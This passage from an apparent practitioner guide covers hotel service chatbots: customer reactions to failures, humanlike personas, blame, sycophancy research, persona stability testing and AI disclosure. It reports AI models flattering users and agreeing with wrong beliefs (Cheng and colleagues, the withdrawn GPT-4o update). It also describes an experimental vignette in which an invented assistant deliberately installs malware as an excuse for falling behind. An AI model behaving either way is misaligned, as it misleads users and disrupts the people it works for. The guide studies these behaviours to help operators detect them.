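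Kuanr and colleagues measured distress in the second and third experiments, and in both it statistically explained some or most of the difference between the two chatbots. Among the patients, it accounted for 0.86 of the 1.2-point gap. Neither anger nor compassion for the chatbot's error explained the gap. But participants reported their distress and their wish to avoid the company in the same questionnaire, so people who had already decided to stay away may have described themselves as more distressed. The researchers did not measure distress in the first experiment, so they did not test whether it explains why chatbots did worse than the human employee.

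### Anger

Crolic and colleagues describe anger as an activating emotion that makes people want to find and punish whoever is responsible. Sadness makes people less active. An angry guest is therefore more likely to leave a one-star rating or post a screenshot, while a distressed guest may just close the window.

It matters when the anger started. A guest who spent 40 minutes on hold before opening the chat was already angry with the hotel when he reached the assistant. In the experiments by Crolic and colleagues, the anger also came first, because people started chatting only after reading about a delayed delivery and a customer service line that kept passing them around.

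The same researchers analysed 461,689 real conversations from 2016 and 2017 between a European phone company's customers and its chatbot. They measured anger by the share of angry words in customers' messages. Further checks suggested that the conversation itself caused some of the anger, for example when the chatbot's understanding varied from one message to the next. An operator can roughly distinguish this anger from anger the customer already felt by checking whether the first angry message comes before or after the chatbot's first mistake.

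Star ratings are a poor way to find angry customers. Only 7.5% of these conversations had a rating, and angrier customers were slightly less likely to leave one. Swearing may also be too common to be a reliable sign of a lost customer. *Don't get irrit-AI-ted* (Cawley, 2026) reported a claim that a third of chatbot users in the United States had sworn at or insulted their chatbots.

### Telling the reactions apart

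These four reactions leave different traces. The table below is a working guide to them and uses invented complaints. Operators should test it on their own records before relying on it.

| Reaction | Typical complaint | Signs in the transcript | What to check first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmet expectations | "I thought it could change my booking." | The user asks for something the chatbot was never able to do, then stops | The welcome message and any advertising |
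| Creepiness | "How did it know that?" | Questions about what the chatbot is or what it knows; refusal to give details | Personal information it used or asked for, and any hint that it was human |
| Distress | "I didn't know what else to do." | A deadline, the same plea several times, then silence | How urgent the problem was and what other help was available |
| Anger | "You people are a joke." | Accusations, insults, threats to complain or cancel | Whether the anger began before the chat |

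Interviews support the idea that people respond quite differently. In *When chatbots fail*, 23 people described anger, frustration, betrayal and "passive defeat". Some looked for support or tried to solve the problem, while others accepted the failure or withdrew. Their complaints included too many questions about sensitive information and "fake humanity", which would both probably come under creepiness in the table.

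Within a few minutes, a guest may go from disappointed to distressed as check-in approaches, and finally to angry. To check whether these reactions can be labelled consistently, two employees could independently label the same 50 transcripts. If they often disagree, the hotel needs clearer definitions before it counts the reactions.

Anger, unlike defeat, prompts complaints, so the people who complain are not typical of those who leave. When the hotel contacts guests who have stopped using the assistant, it could therefore also ask how they felt and what they did next.

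### Does a humanlike chatbot soften a failure?

The three main research teams seem to disagree about whether human features help when a chatbot fails, but they studied different things. Kuanr and colleagues found that human features help, Crolic and colleagues found that they hurt when customers are angry, and Taheri's team argues that they make failures more unsettling.

| | Kuanr and colleagues | Crolic and colleagues (experiments) | Texas A&M |
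|---|---|---|---|
| What differed | Name, picture and first-person wording in a screenshot | Name, picture and "I" in a simulated chat | Nothing the researchers controlled; people reported on chatbots they had used |
| Mood before the chat | Left open | Angry or neutral, depending on the story | Left open |
| What went wrong | The booking failed | The chatbot left the problem for an employee, except where it solved it | Whatever had happened to each person |
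| Main outcome | Wish to avoid the company | Satisfaction, view of the company, wish to buy | Creepiness, willingness to continue |
| Effect of human features | Less avoidance, when the wording was friendly | Worse ratings from angry customers, no clear effect on others | Failures reportedly more unsettling |

The claim from Taheri's team is the weakest of the three because the press release gives no figures for it and the researchers did not vary how humanlike the chatbots were. The conflict between the two sets of experiments is more interesting.

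In one experiment by Crolic and colleagues with 197 people, angry customers gave the humanlike chatbot an average of 2.09 stars out of five and the plain one 2.58. Customers in a neutral mood rated the humanlike one slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the camera experiment, angry customers' interest in buying averaged 2.73 out of 7 after chatting with Jamie, the humanlike chatbot, and 3.57 after chatting with the plain one.

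The phone company's records show a similar pattern but are harder to interpret. Every customer met the same chatbot, a cartoon young woman with a list of likes and dislikes, so the researchers used how often customers typed her name as a measure of how much they treated the chatbot as a person. Among angry customers, those who used the name more gave lower ratings, but this result only just reached statistical significance, despite 34,639 ratings. Using the name also doesn't necessarily mean treating the chatbot as a person, since a customer might type "Well done, Jamie" sarcastically after a useless answer.

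The customer's mood could explain much of the disagreement. When Crolic and colleagues replaced the angry story in their experiment with a sad one, the result reversed. Sad customers gave the humanlike chatbot 2.53 stars and the plain one 1.90. A patient who can't get an appointment a week after heart surgery is probably closer to a sad customer than to an angry one, and Kuanr and colleagues found that distress, not anger, explained their results. A humanlike chatbot may therefore comfort people who want sympathy and provoke people who want someone to blame. This fits both sets of findings but is still a guess, because neither team compared angry and distressed people after an outright failure.

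The chatbot's wording also mattered in the two experiments where Kuanr and colleagues varied it. The humanlike chatbot did better only when its language was friendly, with phrases such as "Yes, Dear. Happy to help." When the language was businesslike, giving the chatbot a name and a face made no significant difference.

| | Businesslike wording | Friendly wording |
|---|---|---|
| Humanlike chatbot | 3.58 | 3.34 |
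| Plain chatbot | 3.87 | 5.27 |

Friendly wording barely helped the humanlike chatbot, but it made the plain one much worse. Much of the apparent benefit of human features in this experiment may therefore be a penalty for using friendly words such as "dear" with patients when the chatbot has no face. Among the UK adults, friendly wording helped the humanlike chatbot about as much as it harmed the plain one.

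Neither team tested a chatbot humanlike enough to reach the uncanny valley. A name and a still picture do not make a chatbot seem almost human, and in one experiment by Crolic and colleagues, people were quite sure they were dealing with software. A fluent voice assistant would be a better test. Human likeness may also matter less in everyday use than these experiments suggest. Bouyzourn and Birch (2025), in *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, surveyed 115 students at the University of Edinburgh and found that perceived expertise significantly predicted their trust in ChatGPT, but perceived human likeness did not.

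Designers can cautiously conclude that solving the customer's problem should come first. In one of Crolic and colleagues' experiments, a name and a face no longer affected angry customers' opinion of the company when the chatbot answered their questions fully. Where many customers arrive angry, as on a complaints page, a chatbot without a name or face is probably safer. Where they are more likely to be worried, a name and a picture may help, provided that the language suits them.

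Setting modest expectations also helps a humanlike chatbot. In a study of 302 angry customers by Crolic and colleagues, the chatbot warned some of them not to get their hopes "too high". Without the warning, customers rated the company 3.90 out of 7 after using the humanlike chatbot and 4.63 after using a plain one. With the warning, the ratings were 4.32 and 4.25. The gap closed partly because the plain chatbot's rating fell, so a company that already uses a plain chatbot may gain nothing from adding a warning.

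All of this evidence on anger comes from older technology. The simulated chats relied partly on drop-down menus, and Crolic and colleagues expected the problem to fade as chatbots improved. Chatbots built on current language models can solve far more problems, but customers may now expect more too. Only a new experiment could show whether the gap between expectation and performance has narrowed.

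### Whom customers blame

Customers can blame an employee for a mistake, but when a chatbot makes one, they tend to blame the company. *Rage Against the Machine* (Pavone, Munzel and Meyer-Waarden, 2023) compared a service failure by a human with one by a chatbot. People did not consider the chatbot responsible because they saw it as having no intentions and no control over what happened, so they held the company more responsible.

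Kuanr and colleagues similarly suggest, to explain their own results, that customers may blame a human's failure on that person but a chatbot's failure on the company for choosing defective technology. The researchers did not measure blame, so this remains an interpretation. If they are right, some complaints will be about the decision to use a chatbot at all ("you'd rather use a bot than pay someone") rather than the answer it gave.

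In two further studies, Pavone and colleagues examined whether a chatbot's humanlike visual features and apparent intentions change whom customers blame. They suggest that a humanlike appearance might reduce blame on the company and help customers cope with the failure. A company might be tempted to use that appearance to deflect blame, but it would still be just as responsible for what its chatbot tells people, and the tactic could backfire, as the human name on Cursor's support bot did.

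Other research on blaming machines has mixed results. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) describes an experiment with 513 people in which an AI received less blame than a person or a corporation for a decision that caused harm. In another, with 248 people, a self-driving car received more blame for an accident than a human driver did. The results may depend partly on who else people can blame. Users of a service chatbot can always blame the company behind it, whose logo usually appears at the top of the chat window.

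### Whether blame spreads to other AI systems

A user who has had a bad experience with one chatbot may hold it against the next one, even if another company runs it. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) found, across 13 studies of government services with 3,724 people, that people generalised more broadly from an AI's failure than from a human's. A claimant who hears that one system wrongly refused someone benefits is likely to doubt other systems too, but would be less inclined to doubt other officials after hearing of one official's mistake. The paper attributes this to people seeing AI systems as more alike than humans are.

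Manoli and colleagues tested whether moral judgements spread in the same way. In their first experiment, 720 people read about a workplace assistant, either a chatbot or a human. The assistant either installed software normally or deliberately downloaded malicious software as an excuse for falling behind, which disrupted its colleagues' work. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how likely such assistants in general were to behave immorally. A second experiment, with 684 people, named the assistant Ezal and asked about AIs and humans in general.

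| Group that participants rated | After normal behaviour | After immoral behaviour | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 | 1.19 |
| Human assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 | 0.82 |
| AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 | 1.10 |
| Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 | 0.10 |

In the first experiment, the assistant's behaviour damaged the reputation of both AI and human assistants, with no statistically significant difference between the two. In the second, it damaged the reputation of AIs but not of humans, which Manoli and colleagues call a double standard. People know many good and bad humans, so one more bad one changes their opinion little, but they may think of AIs as a single group.

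The double standard is in how much opinions changed. AIs started with a better reputation, and even after reading about Ezal's sabotage, people still thought AIs in general were less likely to behave immorally (3.61) than humans in general (4.15). People's belief that AIs would do good fell only slightly, from 4.95 to 4.73.

These experiments measured moral judgements about an invented assistant that meant to cause harm, not whether people stopped using other chatbots. An assistant that gives the wrong closing time for the pool is unlikely to make anyone think AI in general is immoral, but Grok's praise of Hitler might. The findings from government services are a better guide to ordinary errors, although they concern public agencies rather than hotels.

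Bad news about one chatbot can also lead users to blame another. If trust in the hotel's assistant drops in the same week that another company's chatbot makes headlines, the manager may waste days searching for a fault in her own. She could use her regular survey to ask guests how much they trust the hotel's assistant and how much they trust chatbots in general. If only trust in the hotel's assistant falls, the cause is probably at the hotel. If both fall, the cause could be the news, or a failure at the hotel that made guests trust all chatbots less. Comparing the scores with those from a second hotel that uses a different assistant would help to identify the cause, because the news would lower scores there too.

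## Choosing a persona and keeping it stable

If trust has fallen only in the hotel's own assistant, the cause may be its persona rather than a fault in its answers. The manager can change the persona in an afternoon by rewriting a few lines of the system prompt, but choosing a good one takes longer. She has to decide how much personality the assistant shows, how warm it sounds, whether guests can adjust it and whether it may hold opinions. She then has to check that it still behaves that way after forty messages from an angry guest, or after the next update.

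### How much personality to give it

When a guest asks what time the pool closes, an assistant with very little personality might answer "Nine." One with a little more might add that she still has time for a swim after dinner. One with a lot might call the swim a fabulous idea and say it loves water.

In *Vibe Check*, Rahman and Desai (2026) had 150 American adults spend up to ten minutes planning a day trip to New York with a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. They set the chatbot low, medium or high on all of the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability. Fifty people used each version.

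| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1–7) | 5.30 | 5.79 | 5.52 |
| Perceived intelligence (1–5) | 3.88 | 4.31 | 3.82 |
| Intention to use it in future (1–7) | 4.31 | 5.26 | 4.58 |
| People who finished the whole task | 44 of 50 | 41 of 50 | 45 of 50 |

People trusted the medium version significantly more than the low one. The difference in trust between the medium and high versions could easily be due to chance, but people found the high version less intelligent and likeable. Version explained only about 4% of the variation in trust, and the most trusted version did not help more people finish the task.

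The low version was not neutral either. A chatbot low on conscientiousness, agreeableness and emotional stability presumably seems careless and moody, so the result may only show that people prefer a pleasant assistant to an unpleasant one. The experiment varied all five traits together, so it cannot show which of them mattered.

Rahman and Desai also measured participants' personalities. Participants trusted the chatbot more when their traits were closer to its traits (a correlation of 0.29), but much of that link disappeared once the researchers accounted for which version each person had used. The hotel has no good reason to give guests a personality test before answering routine questions.

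A little personality therefore seems safe for a hotel, and may help slightly. The manager can tell she has added too much if replies get longer without becoming more informative, or if the assistant answers a complaint with a joke.

### Warmth and adjustable settings

Kuanr and colleagues found that a humanlike chatbot with friendly wording reduced some customers' wish to avoid a company after a failure, but the warm chatbot that Yazan and colleagues tested made people more likely to accept wrong answers. The manager can partly avoid this trade-off by setting warmth and agreement separately. "I'm sorry, I know that's disappointing, but this booking isn't refundable" is warm and firm. "Refundable" is cold and, if it's false, much more harmful. Warmth has gone too far when a sympathetic reply makes the bad news vague.

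She could also let guests set the tone themselves. Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From Fixed to Flexible*, gave 60 people a chatbot with eight personality sliders, including decency, vibrancy and subservience. Participants had three conversations with it, about a stressful week, a difficult team project and a nightmare about being chased by a giant talking sandwich. They set all the sliders beforehand and could move one after each exchange.

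After using the chatbot, participants rated their trust in it at 3.85 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.57 for automated agents in general before the study. The two scores concern different things, and nobody used a version with a fixed personality, so the difference doesn't show that sliders increase trust. People may simply have enjoyed talking to this chatbot.

How participants used the sliders is more informative. They seldom changed engagement and decency, and they often named those two traits, along with serviceability (how helpful the chatbot is), as relevant. They adjusted neuroticism, instability and subservience much more. Jayasiriwardene and colleagues recommend that designers guarantee engagement, decency and serviceability and let users adjust the other traits. Operators should be wary of letting users adjust the others, because a slider for subservience comes close to letting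 users decide how easily the chatbot gives in to them.

No single persona suited everyone, even for the same task. By the end of the conversation about stress, 47% of participants had settled on a lively, supportive partner and 38% on a calm assistant that was low on most traits but high on serviceability. But a quarter of all participants noticed little effect from the sliders, and seven asked for ready-made personalities as a starting point. The hotel could offer just two, "brief" and "chatty", that differ only in tone and give the same facts and the same answers about refunds.

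### Whether it may hold opinions

If a guest asks whether the tasting menu is worth the money, the assistant could avoid the question, agree with whatever she seems to think, or give its own view.

In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 83 students discuss whether economic growth helps protect the environment. One version of their chatbot always disagreed with the student, one always agreed, and one gave an argument on each side.

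| | Always disagreed | Gave both sides | Always agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1–7) | 4.56 | 5.49 | 5.17 |
| Students who changed their opinion | 59% | 31% | 33% |

The version that students trusted least also changed the most minds, so a low trust score does not mean that a chatbot has little influence. However, each group had fewer than 30 students, and only the difference in opinion change between the disagreeing and two-sided versions was statistically significant.

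Song and colleagues suggest that inconsistency contributed to the loss of trust. When a student came to agree with the disagreeing chatbot, it had to switch sides to keep disagreeing. One student thought it unreliable because "it changed its opinion to mine when I questioned it once". But only two of the 27 students in that group complained about shifting opinions, while three found the chatbot pushy or rigid. Others may have noticed the shifts without mentioning them, but the simpler explanation for the loss of trust is that people dislike constant contradiction.

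Students trusted the two-sided chatbot at least as much as the one that always agreed, which suggests that operators can win trust without flattery. But the topic had no right answer. Giving both sides wouldn't make sense for a factual question, such as whether a guest's booking is refundable.

On matters of taste, the assistant can make a recommendation and give its reason, for example that the tasting menu takes three hours and may not suit small children. It should change the recommendation if the guest supplies a new fact, such as that she is coming without the children, but keep it stable if she only types "Really?"

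### Why a pleasing persona is the hard case

Many persona failures annoy someone, so the operator eventually hears about them. Sycophancy is harder to detect because users may like it. Suppose guests tell the assistant what they believe about their bookings, and half of them are right. The assistant agrees with 95% of the right beliefs and 80% of the wrong ones, so it tells seven guests in eight that they are right. But a guest who gets this confirmation has only a 54% chance of being right (0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.80)), barely more than the 50% chance she had before asking.

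In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in personal advice. They first measured how often 11 language models approved of what a user had done or planned to do, then ran three experiments on how such approval affects people.

The most widely repeated finding is that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The 49% appears to be an average of three figures in percentage points, not a relative increase, which would mean that the models approved 149 times for every 100 times that humans did.

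| Material | Humans approved | Models approved | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,027 requests for advice | 39% | about 87% | 48 points |
| 2,000 Reddit posts whose authors other users had judged to be in the wrong | 0% | 51% | 51 points |
| 6,560 statements about harmful, dishonest or illegal actions | no figure given | 47% | 47 points, if humans approved of none |

The average of 48, 51 and 47 is 48.7. The technology site The Decoder also describes the chart for the first row in percentage points, with individual models 38 to 55 points above the human rate. On ordinary requests for advice, the models therefore approved more than twice as often as humans, and "49% more often" understates the gap. A relative increase can't be calculated for the Reddit posts, because the researchers chose posts whose writers human readers had condemned, which made the human rate zero. An earlier version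 of the article, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), put the overall figure at 50%.

These rates also leave out replies that took no clear position. The typical model gave an explicit verdict on only 885 of the 3,027 requests for advice, so the 87% approval rate applies to those verdicts, not to all the requests.

The experiments involved 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes in which Reddit users had blamed the person who posted. They then read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or criticised it. In the third, people talked to a chatbot for eight rounds about a real conflict from their past. The table compares those who got approval with those who got criticism.

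| | Imagined dispute, first experiment (804 people) | Imagined dispute, second experiment (801 people) | Real conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 62% higher | 43% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to make amends | 28% lower | 21% lower | 10% lower |

When writing to the other person in the dispute, 75% of participants who had read criticism from the chatbot apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read approval. Yet people preferred the approving chatbot. In the first and third experiments, their performance trust in it was 6–8% higher and their moral trust 6–9% higher, and they were 13% more willing to return with similar questions. Some called the approving chatbot "objective" or "fair", although it only repeated their own view.

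Cheng and colleagues compared an approving chatbot with a critical one and had no neutral version, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the apparent gain in trust may therefore be a loss of trust in the chatbot that told people they were wrong. Song and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since their two-sided chatbot did at least as well as the agreeable one. In Cheng and colleagues' third experiment, nobody had judged who was to blame, so some participants may have been right to feel more sure of themselves. Their first two experiments are better evidence that approval misled people, because outsiders had already judged those disputes.

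Changing the chatbot's tone made no significant difference to how far its approval swayed people. A sycophantic reply in a neutral, machine-like style was about as harmful as a warm one. An operator whose assistant gives in too easily therefore can't solve the problem just by making its tone more neutral.

### How users notice flattery

Some users notice sycophancy. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments written between July and December 2025 on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. The easiest clue to spot was praise at the start of replies, even replies to very ordinary questions. Other users ran small experiments. One proposed bad business ideas for a startup, and ChatGPT supported all of them. People also put the same question to another company's chatbot, or asked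 the question again with a different slant to see whether the answer changed.

Their responses varied just as much. Some wrote instructions telling ChatGPT to challenge their reasoning, or asked questions without hinting at the answer they wanted. Others learned to skip the compliments, moved to another chatbot or stopped using AI for personal matters. One user had believed in a project because ChatGPT praised it. When they realised that the praise meant little, they lost all motivation and could no longer tell what was real. This is a severe case of no longer knowing which answers to believe, because a user who knows that the chatbot praises everything cannot tell when its praise is deserved.

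By a rough count of emotional words, about 10% of the discussions were positive about sycophancy or related behaviour and about 9% were negative. Some people dealing with trauma or isolation valued constant affirmation, and Noshin and colleagues argue that removing it entirely might be a mistake. The researchers found these posts by searching for words related to sycophancy, so the percentages do not describe ChatGPT users in general. People who never noticed the flattery would have had little reason to post about it.

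A service chatbot has less need to affirm people than a chatbot that someone uses for comfort.

### Two changes to GPT-4o

OpenAI changed the persona of ChatGPT's main model twice in 2025, and users objected both times, for nearly opposite reasons.

On 25 April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o. Users soon posted examples of it praising terrible ideas, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. In statements on 29 April and 2 May, the company explained that the update had combined several changes that each seemed helpful, including one that used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra training signal. It said that together the changes had weakened the signal that limited sycophancy.

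Before OpenAI launched the update, the standard tests looked good and a small group of trial users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead. Experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest that the trial was misleading because people tend to prefer a chatbot that approves of them. A hotel manager who chooses between two personas by comparing guests' star ratings could make the same mistake.

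On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. In the release notes, OpenAI promised less sycophancy and fewer unnecessary emojis, according to Jayasiriwardene and colleagues. Many users wanted the old model back. Within days, OpenAI restored it for paying customers, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, acknowledged that suddenly removing models people depended on had been a mistake. The company retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, with about two weeks' notice. OpenAI reported that only about 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, but with hundreds of millions of users, that could be hundreds of thousands of people.

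The Reddit posts help explain why they missed it. One person who worked in mental wellness praised GPT-4o for recognising how much courage it takes to seek help. Another complained that it had convinced people they were geniuses. Both described the same affirming manner, which the first user found supportive and the second considered dangerous.

*Generative Confidants* (Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine, 2026) used diaries, interviews and chat records to study 24 people who often used AI for emotional support. It identified familiarity, which grew as the chatbot adapted to the person, as one source of trust. A replacement model may be safer and more capable, but the user has to get to know it. She also can't rely on what she learned about the old model's weaknesses, so she can trust the new one too much or too little for a while.

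Hotel guests are unlikely to grieve over changes to an assistant that tells them about parking, but a regular guest may notice that it has become curt and wonder what else has changed.

### A legal limit on companion-like behaviour

*New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed S9051B on 28 October 2026. The law restricts twelve categories of chatbot features for people under 18, several of which concern the persona. According to the law firm Fox Rothschild, a chatbot may not suggest to a minor that it is human, imply a personal or professional relationship with them, present replies as its own opinions or emotional appeals, or use flattery or sycophancy. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* reports that the state attorney general can enforce the rules on behalf of users who are harmed.

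The law focuses on "AI companions", but as Brinsa explains, it can cover any generative chatbot that gives ongoing, adaptive responses, even if the company never markets it as a friend. Users count as minors until the operator establishes that they are adults. Business products may be exempt, depending on what they can do.

An assistant that only answers questions about a hotel's rooms and parking seems more likely to qualify for an exception than one that chats about anything and remembers past conversations with a child. A persona that calls itself "your personal concierge" might imply a professional relationship. A hotel that serves guests in New York should get legal advice before launching such a persona, and ask when it has to comply, because Brinsa describes the deadline as unsettled.

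### Testing that the persona holds

Before testing anything, the manager needs a written description of the persona that is specific enough for an employee to mark a reply right or wrong. For example, an employee can check whether a reply "apologises once, then states the rule", but "friendly" is too vague to check.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, is a much more ambitious example. It mostly explains the reasons for the behaviour Anthropic wants and keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases. The hotel could do the same on one page. If it explains that the assistant must not give in about refunds because guests may cancel based on its answer, the same reason covers late check-out fees, even if the writer forgot to mention them. A published document only states what a company intends, though, so the operator still has to test what the chatbot does.

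| Test | What the tester does | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Asks the same question many times, in different words | The manner or the advice varies for no good reason |
| Length | Keeps one conversation going for 40 messages or more | The assistant copies the user's mood or drops its own rules |
| Provocation | Insults it, pleads with it, asks it to play someone else | It returns the insult, gives in or takes on the new character |
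| Two-sided questions | Asks "It's refundable, isn't it?" and, in a new chat, "It's not refundable, is it?" | It agrees both times |

Each test needs many attempts. If the persona breaks in 1% of replies, the chance of seeing a break is only 18% in 20 attempts but 95% in 300. A second language model can pick out the suspicious replies so that employees don't have to read all 300, as long as someone also checks a sample of those it passed.

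The most appealing persona may also be the hardest to keep steady. Before their experiment, Rahman and Desai had GPT-4o fill in a personality questionnaire 40 times in each version, giving 200 trait scores per version. The low and high versions hit their targets every time, but the medium one did so only 90% of the time, though its misses were small. An instruction to be extremely cheerful is presumably easier to follow than one to be moderately cheerful.

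A questionnaire that the model fills in about itself also can't show how it will treat a guest. Having people rate the chatbot on a human personality test has problems too. *The Artificial Personality Model* (Dregger, Petz and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 395 people. In the third, a standard Big Five questionnaire gave unreliable ratings of chatbots. Some human traits, such as agreeableness, carried over to machines fairly well, but extraversion did not emerge as a distinct trait. The hotel would learn more by asking its test panel about particular behaviour, such as whether the assistant changed its answer under pressure.

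Long conversations need their own test because a chatbot can gradually drift from its intended persona. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) identified a pattern in the internal activity of several openly available models that indicated how closely each was keeping to its usual assistant character. Simulated conversations about coding kept the models close to that character, while conversations in which a user revealed emotional distress or pressed the model to reflect on its own nature tended to move them away from it. Testing a hotel chatbot with a long series of routine questions about towels might therefore miss the problem. A tester should also play a guest who is stranded and frightened, and one who keeps asking the assistant what it really feels.

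The manager should repeat all the tests whenever she edits the system prompt or the supplier changes the model, and compare the results with saved ones from the old version. Suppose the old version agreed with both sides of 6 out of 100 two-sided questions and the new one does so for 15. If the versions were equally prone to this, a gap at least that large would arise by chance only about 4% of the time, so she has good reason to delay the update. She shouldn't go ahead just because guests rate the new version higher, since they may like it because it agrees with them more.

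Users' memories are a poor substitute for saved results. One Reddit user in the study by Noshin and colleagues recalled GPT-4o's April release as objective and the versions after May as overly agreeable, but OpenAI withdrew an April update for being too agreeable. The user may have had a different April version in mind, or the problem may have continued after the withdrawal, but nobody could tell without records of what each version wrote.

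If the new version passes, the hotel can tell regular guests what will change and when, for example that replies will be shorter and that the assistant will no longer comment on their travel plans. It could also keep the old version available for a few weeks, so that guests have time to adjust and the manager can switch back if she finds a fault the tests missed.

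## Telling users what the chatbot is and how sure it is

An assistant can have a steady persona and still be wrong. In the week after the incident, the hotel's guests accepted 540 of the assistant's 900 right answers and 50 of its 100 wrong ones, making 410 reliance errors (right answers rejected plus wrong answers accepted). If the hotel could show them which answers to doubt, they might accept 810 right answers and only 20 wrong ones, making 110 errors. A blanket warning such as "AI can make mistakes" doesn't show them this, because it applies equally to every answer. If it lowered both acceptance rates by ten percentage points, guests would accept 450 right answers and 40 wrong ones, and errors would rise to 490.

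The hotel could do better by telling guests at the start that the assistant is an AI and what it handles badly. Each answer could show how sure the assistant is and where the information comes from, and the hotel could ask guests to check the answer before they do something expensive.

### Saying that it is an AI

The simplest disclosure is a greeting. Taheri's team recommends a clear statement such as "Hi, I'm your AI assistant", along with an easy way to reach a person, according to the press release from Texas A&M. In the team's survey of people who had booked hotels through chatbots, disclosure weakened the link between inaccurate answers and creepiness, apparently because people blamed mistakes on the limits of AI rather than on deliberate deception. But it strengthened the link between apparent deception and creepiness, because people who knew they were talking to a machine became more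 sensitive to deception.

Inaccuracy had by far the stronger link with creepiness, so disclosure probably reduces discomfort overall if the assistant's main fault is inaccuracy. The press release doesn't give the size of either change. Guests who feel more comfortable aren't necessarily more careful. Someone who dismisses a wrong room rate as a typical AI mistake may still believe the next rate the assistant quotes.

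Disclosure can also reduce trust. Hollenbeck's *Disclosing AI Integration in Hospitality Services Can Erode Customer Trust* describes research by Dogan Gursoy and colleagues at Washington State University. When a service depended on personal attention, as dining recommendations do, customers trusted it less after learning that it used AI. Disclosure made little difference for functional services such as check-in. The researchers attribute the reaction mostly to fears that AI could surpass human intelligence and to a feeling that it threatens what makes humans unique. They advise businesses to use broader terms than "AI", such as "high-tech" or "advanced technology".

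Losing trust can be the correct response to a relevant fact, though this advice treats it as a problem to avoid. A guest who thinks an employee wrote "Your booking is refundable" will assume that someone with authority over refunds has looked at her booking. If software wrote it, and 70 of its 100 refund answers are wrong, she should trust it much less. Lower trust in the refund answers would help her, as it seemed to help Yazan and colleagues' participants when their chatbot was wrong. About 97% of the other answers are right, so losing trust in those would not make her better calibrated. The worry that AI might one day outsmart humanity, for example, is no reason to doubt the breakfast times.

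Neither account reports how many right and wrong answers people accepted, so it's unclear whether disclosure improves reliance. It probably does little by itself, since knowing that an AI wrote an answer doesn't help a guest judge it. Experience doesn't solve this either. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people more familiar with chatbots did worse when the chatbot was wrong.

The hotel should still tell guests that the assistant is a chatbot, because they need to know whether an employee has promised them something. Many guests wouldn't be sure what "high-tech" meant, and those who found out later might feel as deceived as the Cursor customers who had written to "Sam".

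### Stating what it can and cannot do

A statement of scope is more useful than a general warning because users learn which kinds of question the chatbot answers reliably. A hotel chatbot's statement might read: "I can help with opening times, parking and breakfast. I often get refunds wrong, so please check your booking confirmation or ask the front desk." A guest who followed it would ignore the chatbot's answers about refunds and keep using it for everything else.

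The evidence for such statements is thin. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, cite an experiment in which disclaimers about a language model's limitations reduced overtrust. But they also note that warnings to double-check are everywhere on the major AI platforms, and people often accept wrong answers anyway. To test whether naming the weak topic works better, the hotel could show half of its test panel the specific statement and the other half a general one, then count the right and wrong answers each half accepts.

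Guests' own experience may also outweigh anything in the greeting. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, describe earlier research in which an AI's stated confidence influenced whether people thought its answers were correct, but the accuracy people observed had a stronger effect on whether they accepted those answers. A guest who has received two correct answers about refunds may therefore ignore the warning about the third.

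The hotel can avoid this problem by limiting what the assistant does. If 70% of its refund answers are wrong, the assistant probably shouldn't be writing them. *Lighthouse*, the assistant for civil rights archives, can either give answers that experts have written or reviewed, with citations, or use a language model to generate answers without sources. Its designers want it to learn to choose between them based on the benefits and risks of each conversation.

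A hotel could make the choice with a simple rule. Its chatbot would answer refund questions with the approved text, labelled "From our cancellation policy", and use the language model for restaurant tips, labelled "AI suggestion". A guest could still receive accurate policy text that applies to a different type of booking from hers.

### How often models guess

The hotel can't list every weakness in a greeting, so the assistant also needs to admit when it doesn't know something. Models differ widely in how often they do this. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, introduced a test of factual knowledge that includes a "hallucination rate". This is the proportion of wrong answers among all of a model's responses that weren't correct, including those where it admitted that it didn't know.

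In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at maximum effort, gave wrong answers to 51% of questions beyond its knowledge, down from 92% for its predecessor. The firm's list of results shows a rate of only 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon at high effort.

The guessing rate alone does not determine how many wrong answers users see, because that also depends on how much the model knows:

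Share of all questions answered wrongly = (1 − accuracy) × guessing rate

The most accurate model on the Artificial Analysis list, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, answered 79% of the questions correctly. A model with that accuracy would get 10.5% of all questions wrong if it guessed half the time when it didn't know the answer, and 0.8% wrong if it guessed 4% of the time. A model that also guessed 4% of the time but knew only half the answers would get 2% wrong and leave 48% unanswered, and many hotel guests would stop using it.

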